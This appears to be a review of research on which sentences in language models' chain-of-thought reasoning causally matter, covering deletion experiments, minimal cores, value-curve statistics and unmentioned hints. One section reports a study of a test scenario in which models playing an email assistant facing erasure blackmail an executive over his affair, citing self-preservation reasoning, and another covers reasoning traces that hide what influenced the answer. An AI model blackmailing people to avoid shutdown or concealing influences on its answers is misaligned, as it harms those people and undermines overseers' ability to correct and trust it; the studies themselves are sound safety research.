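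Dalton found signs that later reasoning attends to a few earlier sentences when Olmo-3-7B-Instruct solves addition problems in writing. In one line, the model might work out that the tens column gives 12, so it must carry 1, and in the next line it adds that 1 to the hundreds. Dalton hid lines like the first while the model continued its working, and counted how often the digit in the relevant column changed in problems the model otherwise got right.

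Hiding only the line that used the carry did little more damage than hiding a random line. When Dalton also hid the line before it, the final version of the model made significantly more changes than with two random lines hidden. For the earliest of the three training checkpoints, the difference was within the margin of error. Hiding both lines also disturbed other digits and the model's ability to finish, so losing the carry may not explain the whole effect. Still, a small effect from hiding one sentence is weak evidence that the model does not use that sentence's content.

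*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduces AttriCoT, a method that can also use the effects of removing several pieces of text at once. The paper criticizes the suppression method in *Thought Anchors* for suppressing only one sentence at a time, and for using KL divergence, which measures changes across all possible next tokens rather than the change in the probability of what the model actually wrote.

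AttriCoT splits the question and the output into units, mostly at blank lines. It deletes some of them and records the average log probability per token of each later unit. It then fits a linear causal model,

Lₜ = γₜ + Σ βₛₜIₛ,

where Lₜ is the average log probability of unit t, Iₛ is 1 if the earlier unit s is present and 0 if not, γₜ is a constant, and βₛₜ is the estimated influence of s on t.

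By default, however, AttriCoT also deletes only one unit at a time. βₛₜ is then the fall in log probability when unit s is missing, which can be found by subtraction without fitting the model. An extended version makes twice as many deletions, half of which remove a random pair of units.

To compare methods, the researchers deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how far the log probability of each later unit fell. The table shows the results on GSM8K, with higher scores meaning larger falls.

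| Model | KL divergence, no logarithm | AttriCoT | AttriCoT with pairs | Attention in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 196 | 231 | 232 | 107 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 182 | 217 | 219 | 111 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 123 | 139 | 140 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 161 | 167 | 168 | 58 |

AttriCoT scores 3% to 19% higher than KL divergence and led in nearly every comparison on four other datasets. It has an advantage on this test because it ranks units by the fall in log probability, and larger falls score higher. Both methods deleted text here, so the comparison tests how to score a deletion, not whether to use attention suppression.

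Adding pairs improved the scores by less than 1%, but this does not show that duplicated information is rare. An output with 100 units has 4,950 possible pairs, and the extended method tries only about 100 of them, so it will usually miss the two units that contain the same information. The method's linear equation also cannot represent a case where either unit alone is enough.

The last column comes from a method that uses less compute. It zeroes attention to a unit in a single layer and estimates the effect on the output. Its scores are 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's, so intervening in one layer misses much of a unit's influence.

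AttriCoT's scores also provide a direct measure of concentration. For each unit, the researchers converted the influences of the n earlier units into shares pₛ and calculated the normalized entropy,

E = −Σ pₛ ln pₛ / ln n.

The entropy E is 0 if a unit depends on one earlier unit and 1 if it depends equally on all of them. Equal dependence on 10 of 100 earlier units gives 0.5. Influence was most diffuse in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, followed by Qwen3-8B. In all four models, entropy fell sharply at the end of the output, so the last units depended on fewer earlier ones. Influence also dropped quickly over the first few steps of distance and then levelled off into a long tail, which suggests that much of what a step uses comes from the steps just before it.

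### Deleting high-attention sentences from training data

Hartman and colleagues use high-attention sentences to make a strong model's published traces less useful for training a smaller "student" model, while keeping the traces readable. Their method deletes between 5 and 30 sentences from each finished trace without changing the final answer.

Deleting random sentences reduced the student's accuracy substantially less than the main method did, in a test with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. This result supports the view that some sentences contribute more than others to what a student learns, but it comes from only one pair of models. The main method also had no effect on students trained on MMLU-Pro traces.

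The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The method deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, and uses attention scores only to choose among sentences of the same category. Random deletion removes more calculations and recalled facts, so the category alone could explain the difference. Deleting the highest-scoring plans from one set of traces and the lowest-scoring plans from another would separate the two explanations. Even then, the result would only show what a student model learns from a trace, which may differ from what the teacher model needed to reach its answer.

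## What happens when a sentence is removed?

Deleting one sentence from a finished trace usually leaves the answer unchanged. Nikankin and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and the 1.5B, 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They kept the rest of the trace and either deleted one sentence, replaced it with filler ("Let me think..."), had another model paraphrase it, or swapped the model's activations for that sentence with averages from unrelated contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on how often the model answered correctly.

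Deleting one sentence may leave the answer unchanged because the model can recover it from the others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) shows that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself, deleting one sentence can disrupt at most 1/k of them. When a deletion changes nothing, the model may therefore have ignored the sentence or found the same content elsewhere.

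Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that a model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning. On these problems, the models needed the trace as a whole, but removing any one sentence rarely changed the answer. To find out which parts of the trace were necessary, the researchers had to remove many sentences at once.

### The shortest trace that still works

Nikankin and colleagues look for the "core" of a trace, the shortest subset of its sentences that passes two tests. One is sufficiency: at least four of five answers forced from the subset must be correct. The other, attainability, excludes subsets that the model would hardly ever write. It uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to the model. Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and it rises as the text becomes less probable. With x for the question, T for the subset, o for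 the full trace and d for the correct answer given at once,

Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(o | x)] / [PPL(d | x) − PPL(o | x)].

The score is 1 if the subset is as probable as the full trace, and 0 if it is as improbable as the immediate answer. The minimum score is 0.8, which is lenient. If the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5 and the immediate answer 21.5, a subset with a perplexity as high as 5.5 still passes. When Nikankin and colleagues varied the minimum from 0.6 to 0.9 on MATH-500, the size of the cores hardly changed.

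A trace of fifty sentences has more than a quadrillion subsets, too many to test. Nikankin and colleagues instead deleted sentences that gave the answer away, then kept the shortest prefix that still passed both tests. This prefix contained between 34% and 64% of the sentences on average, depending on the model and dataset. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai and Yan (2026) could cut even more from the end of traces. Across four models and two mathematics benchmarks, they removed 61% to 93% of the steps and still got the correct answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median trace needed only its first step. The models could evidently answer many of those questions almost immediately, and Nikankin and colleagues had excluded such questions.

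A greedy search deletes one sentence at a time from the prefix, starting with those that have the least influence on later text, and restores a sentence if the remaining text fails either test. It stops when no single deletion passes both tests. To estimate influence, Nikankin and colleagues calculate how strongly a small change in the model's numerical representation of one sentence would affect the probabilities of the tokens in a later one. They also use these estimates to discard the least influential sentences in bulk before the search begins. For comparison, they run the search in random order without the bulk step. The table shows the average size of the core as a share of the prefix on MATH-500 and on HARP, a larger set of mathematics problems.

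| Model | HARP, by influence | HARP, random order | MATH-500, by influence | MATH-500, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0% | 26.2% | 30.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4% | 29.7% | 22.1% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0% | 29.2% | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1% | 32.1% | 27.8% | 30.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

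Multiplying the averages gives cores of roughly 10 to 17 sentences, from traces that averaged 68 to 191 sentences. These cores are a small part of the trace, but they are much longer than the one or two sentences that would carry the decision under the pivotal view.

The choice of traces probably makes the cores look smaller. Nikankin and colleagues deleted the sentences that give the answer away, then kept only the traces whose remaining text was still enough to reconstruct the answer. For the 14B model on HARP, this left 1,022 of 3,014 traces. The kept traces were probably more redundant than the dropped ones. The samples are still fairly large, with 726 to 2,430 traces per model on HARP and 114 to 235 on MATH-500.

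### One core or many?

In nine of the ten comparisons, searching by influence produced a smaller core than searching in random order, but only by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. If the order matters so little, many different subsets may suffice.

Suppose a trace states each of twelve necessary facts twice. None of the 24 sentences is necessary, because each has a copy. Any subset with one copy of each fact is a core, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 cores. Every search ends with twelve sentences, but two searches that remove sentences in random order would share only six of them on average. If a trace had only one core, every order of removal would end at the same sentences, provided that adding a sentence to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. The differences in the table therefore suggest that at least some traces have several stopping points.

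Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the sufficiency test uses only five answers. A subset that leads to the correct answer only 60% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing. The search tests many subsets, so some deletions probably succeed by luck, and the final cores may be less reliable than the 80% minimum suggests. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* shows signs of the same problem. Its search also deletes a step only if the answer stays the same, but the final cores preserved the answer in an average of only 86% of cases across four models and six benchmarks.

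The same paper shows that it matters which sentences are removed. Deleting 40% of the steps at random, without checking the answer, preserved the answer 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a greedy search. Nikankin and colleagues can delete sentences in random order because their search reverses every deletion that fails a test. Their probes also predicted, well above chance, which sentences survived this search, so the surviving sentences have something in common.

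A single search therefore cannot identify a definitive set of important sentences. Some sentences in the core it finds may appear in every possible core, while others remain only because the search happened to delete their duplicates first. Repeating the search on the same trace with many random deletion orders would separate the two groups, since only sentences that appear in every core should remain every time.

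Scores from single deletions have the opposite weakness, because a step scores almost nothing if another step repeats its content. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* reports that the three most necessary steps account for 65% of all measured necessity in traces of about ten steps, compared with 30% under an even split. But the paper measures a step's necessity as the harm done by deleting only that step, divided by the total harm from all such deletions. If most of the content appears twice, that total will be small and a few unrepeated steps will account for most of it.

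### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that can give credit to a repeated sentence. They change the numbers in a sentence by 1 to 3, or delete the sentence if it has none. They then make the model answer immediately after that point and record its confidence in the answer it gives after the full trace. They do this once with the earlier trace intact and once with the numbers in the earlier trace changed. If the sentence correctly repeats an earlier calculation, the confidences might be as follows.

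| Earlier trace | Sentence intact | Sentence changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Numbers changed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two differences. Writing N for the difference with the earlier trace intact and S for the difference with its numbers changed,

TTS = (|N| + |S|) / 2.

The invented sentence scores 0.35. It would score zero on a test of necessity alone, because the repetition is unnecessary while the original calculation is still there.

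For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, including 2.3% that scored above 0.7. On this measure, those 6.4% had almost all the influence, since they contributed at least 0.028 to the mean (0.023 × 0.7 + 0.041 × 0.3).

Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations. Later steps score higher on average, but high-scoring and decorative steps alternate within a trace, so cutting it at one point cannot separate the steps the model uses from those it does not.

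"Decorative" is too strong a word for many of these steps. The score relies on forced answers, so early plans and sentences like the one about closed rows in the theatre example score low. A step can also score low because the answer is already certain. In one trace from Nemotron3-Nano, changing a correct check shifted confidence by less than one hundred-billionth, but the same check might have corrected a trace that contained an error.

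Deleting low-scoring steps together better tests whether the model needs them. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning on MATH, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces shortened this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, which they describe as a 66% reduction but is actually one third. Some of the original text was therefore unnecessary for this task.

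### When the idea comes back

A model that rewrites the rest of the trace after a deletion can restore the missing content or find another way to the answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) tests this by replacing a step with a corrupted one and letting the model continue. A step scores highly if the replacement repeatedly makes a successful trace fail. On ten questions, pruning the traces raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88. Part of the rise is automatic because pruning removes low-scoring steps, but the rise is also consistent with each step mattering more once the alternatives are gone.

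Removing a sentence can understate the effect of the idea it expresses, because the model may restore the idea later. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 80% of rollouts that contain a certain idea and in 20% of rollouts that don't. A researcher removes the sentence that expresses the idea, but the idea returns in 90% of rollouts. The overall rate of blackmail is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, only six percentage points lower than with the sentence in place. The KL divergence between the outcomes with and without the sentence is about 0.01. If the idea had never returned, it would have been 0.83.

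Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before its content stays away:

1. Remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are more similar than the median pair, remove the new sentence, add one to the count and let the model continue from there.
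4. Stop when no sentence is close enough, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

They then measure importance using only rollouts from which the content has disappeared. They call this counterfactual++ importance. For sentence i it is

D( P(answer | nothing from position i onward resembles sentence i) ‖ P(answer | sentence i is present) ),

where D is the KL divergence. Macar and colleagues describe the content as absent from the entire trace, but the condition covers only the text from position i onward. If the model expressed the same idea earlier, that copy remains in the prefix.

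### The blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a test scenario from Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. At 4:53 pm it reads that the firm will erase it at 5 pm. Other emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of erasing it, is having an affair.

The four models were a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces from each model, all of which led to blackmail, and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence's function.

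Ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for all kinds of sentence. Under counterfactual++ importance, plans scored higher, while self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. These were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Plans and sentences that identify leverage over Kyle lasted longer. Macar and colleagues infer that the decision to blackmail comes from finding leverage and making a plan, and that talk of survival is more likely a rationalization.

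Plans score high partly because the measure keeps only rollouts in which no plan to threaten Kyle reappears. This excludes most rollouts that end in a threat, so the remaining ones will contain less blackmail even if the original sentence did nothing to start the plan.

The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because a similar selection effect and the labelling rules should both have raised it. Rollouts that never mention survival are probably less likely to end in blackmail for other reasons too, and the rules count a plan that emphasises survival as self-preservation. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had little effect.

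Still, scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are suspiciously small. If two outcomes were reasonably common, two batches of 100 rollouts with the same underlying rates would typically differ by about 0.01 by chance alone. The scores may come from pooling many rollouts, or nearly all rollouts at these points may have ended the same way, in which case hardly any sentence there could have changed the outcome.

The threat of being erased also remains in the emails after every statement about survival is removed, so a model could respond to it without writing about it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such internal causes, and they call the result a null finding in one specific scenario.

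### One idea in several places

When a model repeats an idea throughout a trace, the idea's influence looks diffuse if researchers delete one sentence at a time and concentrated if they delete every sentence that expresses it. Suppose removing ten sentences together lowers the probability of an answer by 0.6. If the sentences contribute separately and equally, removing each one lowers it by 0.06. If they all express the same idea, the probability stays the same until researchers remove the last one, then falls by the full 0.6. Removing a single sentence has little or no effect in either case, so researchers have to remove sentences in groups to tell the two apart.

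When the influence is concentrated in one idea that the trace repeats, no single sentence is pivotal. Repetition gives readers several chances to notice the idea, but changing the outcome requires removing every copy and keeping the model from writing another.

A resilient idea may also barely move the value curve, because the model was likely to have the idea anyway. In the invented blackmail case, the chance of blackmail was at least 74% before the sentence and 80% after it, so the sentence's advantage was at most 0.06. But permanently removing the idea would have lowered the chance to 20%. In the real scenario, the affair is in the emails, so many rollouts will probably mention it whichever sentence a researcher removes. The blackmail depends on that information, but the model had it before writing the first sentence of the trace.

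## How many apparent turning points survive statistical controls?

Part of the movement in any estimated value curve is sampling noise. If a prefix has true value p, an estimate from n rollouts has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 rollouts per sentence, as in the experiment by Bogdan and colleagues, and p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07.

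Even if no sentence had any effect, chance would typically produce a difference as large as about 0.2, or 2.8 standard errors, somewhere in a trace of average length (144 sentences). On the plot, the chosen answer would seem to go from, say, 40% to 60% of rollouts at a single sentence.

A real change of 0.05, meanwhile, is smaller than its standard error. A test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about one time in nine. To detect a change of size δ between neighbouring prefixes 80% of the time, a researcher needs about

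n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

rollouts per prefix. At p = 0.5, that is about 390 for a change of 0.1 and 1,570 for a change of 0.05. Noise therefore produces false pivotal sentences and hides diffuse influence, and both errors favour the pivotal view.

Noise also accounts for most of the total squared change on such a plot. On average, it adds 2p(1 − p)/n to each squared difference, which is 0.005 here, or 0.72 over 144 sentences near p = 0.5. Without noise, the expected total is at most 0.25.

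### Pooling the rollouts of neighbouring steps

Rollouts from neighbouring prefixes can help distinguish real changes in value from chance deviations. If the estimate for one prefix happens to be too high, the curve seems to rise at one sentence and fall back at the next, whereas a real change lasts until something else alters the value.

In *Forking Fast*, a follow-up to the 2024 work on forking tokens, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the movement is noise. On 100 multiple-choice questions, they drew 200 continuations at every token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers and at every sentence of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's. For two questions they drew 1,000 at every position, and the curves became smooth except at a few points where the answer distribution changed sharply.

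They also showed that averaging over neighbouring sentences improves the estimates. With 30 continuations per sentence, this averaging made the estimates for the reasoning model about as accurate as three times as many continuations would have. This could not work if most sentences shifted the value substantially. The disagreement between repeated estimates of the same position also shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, but this result is less informative because it would happen with a curve of any shape.

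Du and colleagues use the same idea to decide which steps matter. They call a step consequential if it changes the value by more than 0.1.

1. Estimate the value at each prefix from 50 rollouts.
2. Divide the curve into flat segments. A segment in which K of N rollouts reach the answer has p̂ = K/N and a cost of −[K ln p̂ + (N − K) ln(1 − p̂)], which is low when one constant value fits well. Each boundary adds a fixed penalty, and an algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the division with the lowest total.
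3. For each boundary, compute the probability that the values on its two sides differ by more than 0.1, and keep the boundary if that probability is at least 95%.
4. Discard the boundary if the data cannot place it at one particular step.

The penalty is set high enough that at most 2% of simulated flat curves get any boundary. A 25-step segment pools 1,250 rollouts, so a jump of 0.1 between two such segments is detectable. With only 50 rollouts on each side, a jump would have to be about 0.28 to be detected reliably.

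The alternative is to test every step separately against its neighbour. The table compares the two approaches on Du and colleagues' four sets of responses: Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B with thinking mode off, and Qwen3-1.7B with it on.

| | Each step tested separately | Change-point method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flat curves with a false label | 14–25% | 0.01–0.04% |
| Simulated jumps of 0.2 found at the right step | 38–42% | 73–77% |
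| Labelled steps in real traces that the other half of the rollouts confirmed | 10–36% | 97–99% |

In real traces, separate tests flagged three to ten times as many steps as the change-point method did. Only 10% to 35% of the steps they flagged were at or next to a consequential step. On a subset of the data, the stretches that the change-point method classified as flat contained only 1.17 times as many flags as noise alone would produce. Most of the apparent turning points found by separate tests therefore do not survive statistical controls.

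The method found 17,310 boundaries, of which 10,061 passed the size test and 7,563 also passed the location test. It misses about half of all simulated jumps of 0.15, so it probably undercounts consequential steps, even by its own definition.

### Do flat segments assume the pivotal picture?

A model made of flat segments can only represent change as jumps, so it could make a gradual rise look like a single decisive step. Du and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where the method labelled a single step as consequential in 81% of curves that rose evenly over five steps and 67% of those that rose over ten. Confirmation by the other half of the rollouts shows that the value changed, but it can't show that the change was sudden, because both halves contain the same gradual rise.

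They therefore checked how often real curves drift. Among segments of at least five steps, 10.6% to 15.2% tested positive for a steady trend, compared with the 5% expected if the segments were flat. They also refitted the curves with half the penalty and looked for staircases, meaning two or more jumps in the same direction, each below 0.1 and together at least 0.15. When the target was the trace's own answer, 4.2% to 13.0% of curves had staircases, with the highest share in thinking mode.

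Du and colleagues conclude that gradual rises affect at most a few per cent of curves in most of their data. But the staircase check may miss many gradual rises, because their simulations show that the method usually fits a short rise as one jump, and the check does not count a single jump of 0.3 as a staircase. The trend test has a similar weakness, since it examines only the stretches left after the method has placed its boundaries.

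A gradual change over five steps is still quite concentrated in a trace of several hundred steps, so the check matters more for the claim that one step was decisive than for the claim that the value moved within a short passage.

### About one consequential step per response

With thinking off, 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential on five mathematics benchmarks and 2.3% on a sixth. With thinking on, the share was about 0.5% on AIME 2024. Part of this difference comes from length, because thinking traces have hundreds of steps, while non-thinking traces usually have dozens.

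The difference is smaller when counted per response. Du and colleagues found 2,425 consequential steps in about 1,800 responses without thinking, or 1.3 per response, and 617 in 731 responses with thinking, or 0.8 per response. Few steps are consequential, then, but many responses contain at least one. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have misplaced a point and found a sign error. The chance that it would reach its eventual answer, which was correct, rose from about 52% to 94%.

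The median jump was about 0.31. Its square, 0.096, is more than a third of the expected total of squared changes for a question where the model gives the chosen answer half the time. A typical consequential step is therefore large, but other steps can still account for much of the movement.

Responses to harder problems are more likely to contain a consequential step, as the AIME results showed. On GSM8K with thinking on, consequential steps occurred mainly in responses that ended in a wrong answer, as expected from the value curve. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, the curve for a correct response can rise by only 0.05 unless it falls first, while the curve for a wrong response has to fall by 0.95 over the course of the response.

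### Gradual and sudden climbs

Du and colleagues also sorted whole curves by shape. The first row of the table measures the chance of a correct answer over all responses from Qwen3-1.7B. The other rows cover only wrong responses and measure the chance of the answer the model eventually gave. Their ranges span the three model sizes run without thinking.

| Shape of the curve | Thinking off | Thinking on |
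|---|---|---|
| Correct answer likely at every step | 24% | 61% |
| Wrong answer likely at every step | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Gradual climb to a wrong answer | 39–46% | 59% |
| Sudden climb to a wrong answer | 48–56% | 24% |

Wrong answers seldom look inevitable from the start, and with thinking on, the model usually approaches them without a single dominant step. This supports the diffuse view for thinking models less than it first appears to, because a climb counts as sudden only if one step covers at least half of it. A curve that reaches its answer in three equal jumps therefore counts as gradual. So does a climb from 0.05 to 1 that includes one typical consequential step of 0.31, which is about a third of the distance.

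Trace length may also contribute. Thinking mode spreads the reasoning over many more steps, so a passage that forms one step in a short response may be several steps in a long one. Grouping the thinking traces' steps into blocks to give both kinds of response the same number of units would show how much of the difference remains.

Du and colleagues infer from the first row that thinking and larger size help mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The share also rises from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models without thinking. But a step counts as high when at least 32 of its 50 rollouts reach the answer, so a trace whose true chance of reaching the answer stays at 0.8 will usually pass at every step, even though one in five attempts from it fails. They also left out thinking responses with more than 600 steps, 19% of the total.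 These probably came mostly from hard problems, so the 61% is likely to be too high for the full set.

As in the multiplication example, a high value at the start may simply mean that the model is nearly certain to work out the answer. The increase from 24% to 61% could therefore occur even if the model depends heavily on its trace.

### Other counts of sharp changes

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for sharp changes without a change-point model. They studied six models on AIME 2024, estimated the value from 128 rollouts, and kept only correct traces on problems that the model did not always solve. Between 36% and 62% of traces, depending on the model, contained an "insight", a steep rise in value within a short stretch of text. They take this to suggest that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps.

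Selecting correct traces on hard problems makes steep rises more likely, because such a trace starts with a low value and must end at 1. Many traces in the same data contain no insight, including 64% of those from Qwen3-32B, the larger of the two reasoning models.

Bachmann and colleagues were surprised that only 15% to 45% of correct traces rose without a substantial drop. But correct traces rise only on average, so single traces can still fall. Noise probably lowers that share further. According to *Cliff Tokens*, a drop of more than 0.1 between neighbouring estimates disqualified a trace. With 128 rollouts and a true value of 0.5, chance alone produces such a drop in about one comparison in 18.

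*Cliff Tokens* uses a threshold that allows for noise. A token counts as a cliff if the chance of a correct answer, estimated from 64 rollouts before and after the token, falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. Across seven models and 230 mathematics problems, 358 of 1,610 traces contained at least one cliff. Some of these could still be false, because the rule tests each token separately. Where the true chance of a correct answer stays at 0.5, the rule will produce a spurious cliff every few hundred tokens.

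The researchers therefore drew new continuations that they had not used to find the cliffs. For Llama-3.1-8B's failed attempts on GSM1K, a set of school word problems, 60% of new continuations from just before the first cliff were correct, compared with 23% from just after it. So at least some of the sharp drops are real, and a single token can cause them.

However, 32.4% of the traces with a cliff still ended correctly, so a real drop need not settle the answer. In one of Qwen3-4B's attempts at an AIME problem, the value fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It then recovered to 0.80 when the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

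### Would a fresh start have done as well?

Some apparent breakthroughs are caused by token limits rather than noise. Researchers usually limit how many tokens a rollout may contain. Suppose a model always solves a problem but needs 5,000 tokens in total, and each rollout may add only 1,000. Rollouts that start before token 4,000 will all fail, and those that start at or after it will all succeed. The measured success rate jumps from 0 to 1 at token 4,000 because the remaining work now fits within the limit, even though no sentence there changed anything.

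Bulut, whose difficulty control exposed the weakness of early probes, built a second control for this problem. He cut a trace after t tokens and let the model continue with a budget of B more. He then compared its success rate with that of new attempts from the bare question, which could use as many tokens as the prefix and continuation combined:

advantage over restarting = success(prefix of t tokens, budget B) − success(no prefix, budget t + B).

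Bulut applied this to 89 MATH problems and two small models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, with one trace per model and problem (178 in total). He cut the traces at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and let the model write up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning plus an answer from each cut. He counted a problem as solved from a given point if at least three of four continuations were correct, and credited the prefix only if its advantage was at least 0.5.

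| Outcome | Ministral-3 3B | Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the first 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Solved by a restart with 4,096 tokens | 33 | 4 |
| Solved only from the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Solved partway, without a large enough advantage | 2 | 3 |
| Solved from a prefix that restarts could not match | 0 | 1 |
| Not solved | 29 | 55 |

The model reached a point whose value restarts could not match in only one of the 178 combinations. Two others had a large enough advantage at equal length, but a restart with 4,096 tokens also solved them. The proportion of 1 in 178 exaggerates how rare such points are, because 84 combinations were never solved and 43 were solved almost immediately, leaving 51 in which a breakthrough partway through could have appeared.

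The token limit explains some of the apparent breakthroughs. On several problems, Ministral-3 seemed to have a breakthrough in the middle of its trace, but it solved the same problems from a 16-token prefix once Bulut raised the continuation limit to 4,096 tokens. On the 42 problems in his last batch that Ministral-3 had not solved at once, the share it solved from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. For Gemma-4, the share stayed at 10% to 12%.

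Long prefixes were still useful. In all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, continuing the trace succeeded more often than restarting, with a median advantage of 0.31. But these nine belonged to a group of 13 cases, and in 11 of the 13, a restart with the largest budget also solved the problem. He concludes that accumulated reasoning mostly saves tokens and seldom leads to an answer that would otherwise be unreachable.

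Visible changes of strategy also seem to bring few breakthroughs. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they are infrequent, that traces containing them are generally less accurate, and that changes accompanied by better performance are extremely rare. Models may change strategy mainly when they are already doing badly on a problem, so the lower accuracy does not show that the changes cause errors.

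The restart control can exclude a sentence that a particular run depended on if the model has many other ways to reach the answer. Suppose new attempts at a problem succeed 80% of the time. In one run, the model adopts a wrong formula and the value falls to 0.2. A later sentence corrects the formula and raises the value to 1. That sentence has an advantage of 0.8, but the prefix ending with it is only 0.2 better than a restart, so Bulut would not count it.

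The control also covers only correct answers, so it misses steps that lead to wrong answers. The measurements are coarse as well, because with four continuations per cut, a state with a true success rate of 50% is counted as solved 31% of the time. Bulut leaves the question of whether the underlying value curves are gradual or stepped to future work.

### Cutting the trace just before a jump

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether large jumps in a model's confidence mark steps that the answer depends on. After each step, they read the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal activations, then found the largest jump in that probability that the text did not reveal. They cut the trace just before the jump, made the model answer, and compared the result with that of cutting the same trace one or two steps earlier or later.

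Cutting the trace before the jump was expected to lower accuracy. Across 410 traces from eight open-weight models and seven benchmarks, accuracy was instead 4.6 percentage points higher than with the neighbouring cut (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 8.5) and 16.1 points higher than with a cut at a random step. The models could evidently answer about as well without the text at the jump.

A follow-up on 73 traces complicates this reading. The cut before the jump was 2.7 points worse than its neighbours, which could be chance, while the cut just after the jump was 13.7 points better than its own. If the step at the jump supplies something the answer needs, a cut after it should do better than earlier cuts and about as well as later ones. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the cut after the jump keeps the moment of commitment and removes only redundant text.

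Li and colleagues chose the largest change in either direction, so some jumps may be falls in the probability of the correct answer. Stopping just before a fall would raise accuracy. Separating rises from falls would make the test clearer, but it would still rely on forced answers, which overstate the importance of the last line of a calculation.

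## Do hints and biases act through one sentence or many?

On mathematics problems, the trace usually includes whatever changed the answer, such as a plan, a formula or a miscount. Other influences can go unmentioned: a model may choose option B more often when the prompt says a professor favours it, even in traces that never mention the professor. Researchers call a trace unfaithful when it leaves out something that affected the answer.

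Macar and colleagues considered several ways an unmentioned hint could act. It could lead the model to write one glaringly bad argument. It could affect only the start of the trace, where the model frames the question, or only the end, where it weighs the evidence. Or it could slightly bias many choices along the way.

### Moving a hinted trace to an unhinted question

To test whether a hint acts through one sentence or many, Macar and colleagues developed transplant resampling, which copies text written with a hint into a prompt without one. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer a set of MMLU questions, each 100 times with a hint towards a wrong option and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

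1. Keep the first i sentences of the trace.
2. Place them after the same question, without the hint.
3. Draw 100 rollouts and count how many end in the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for every i.

The hint is no longer in the prompt, so it can affect these rollouts only through the sentences it helped to produce. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the hinted trace, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The unhinted model did not immediately backtrack from the transplanted text, which suggests that the bias in that text was subtle.

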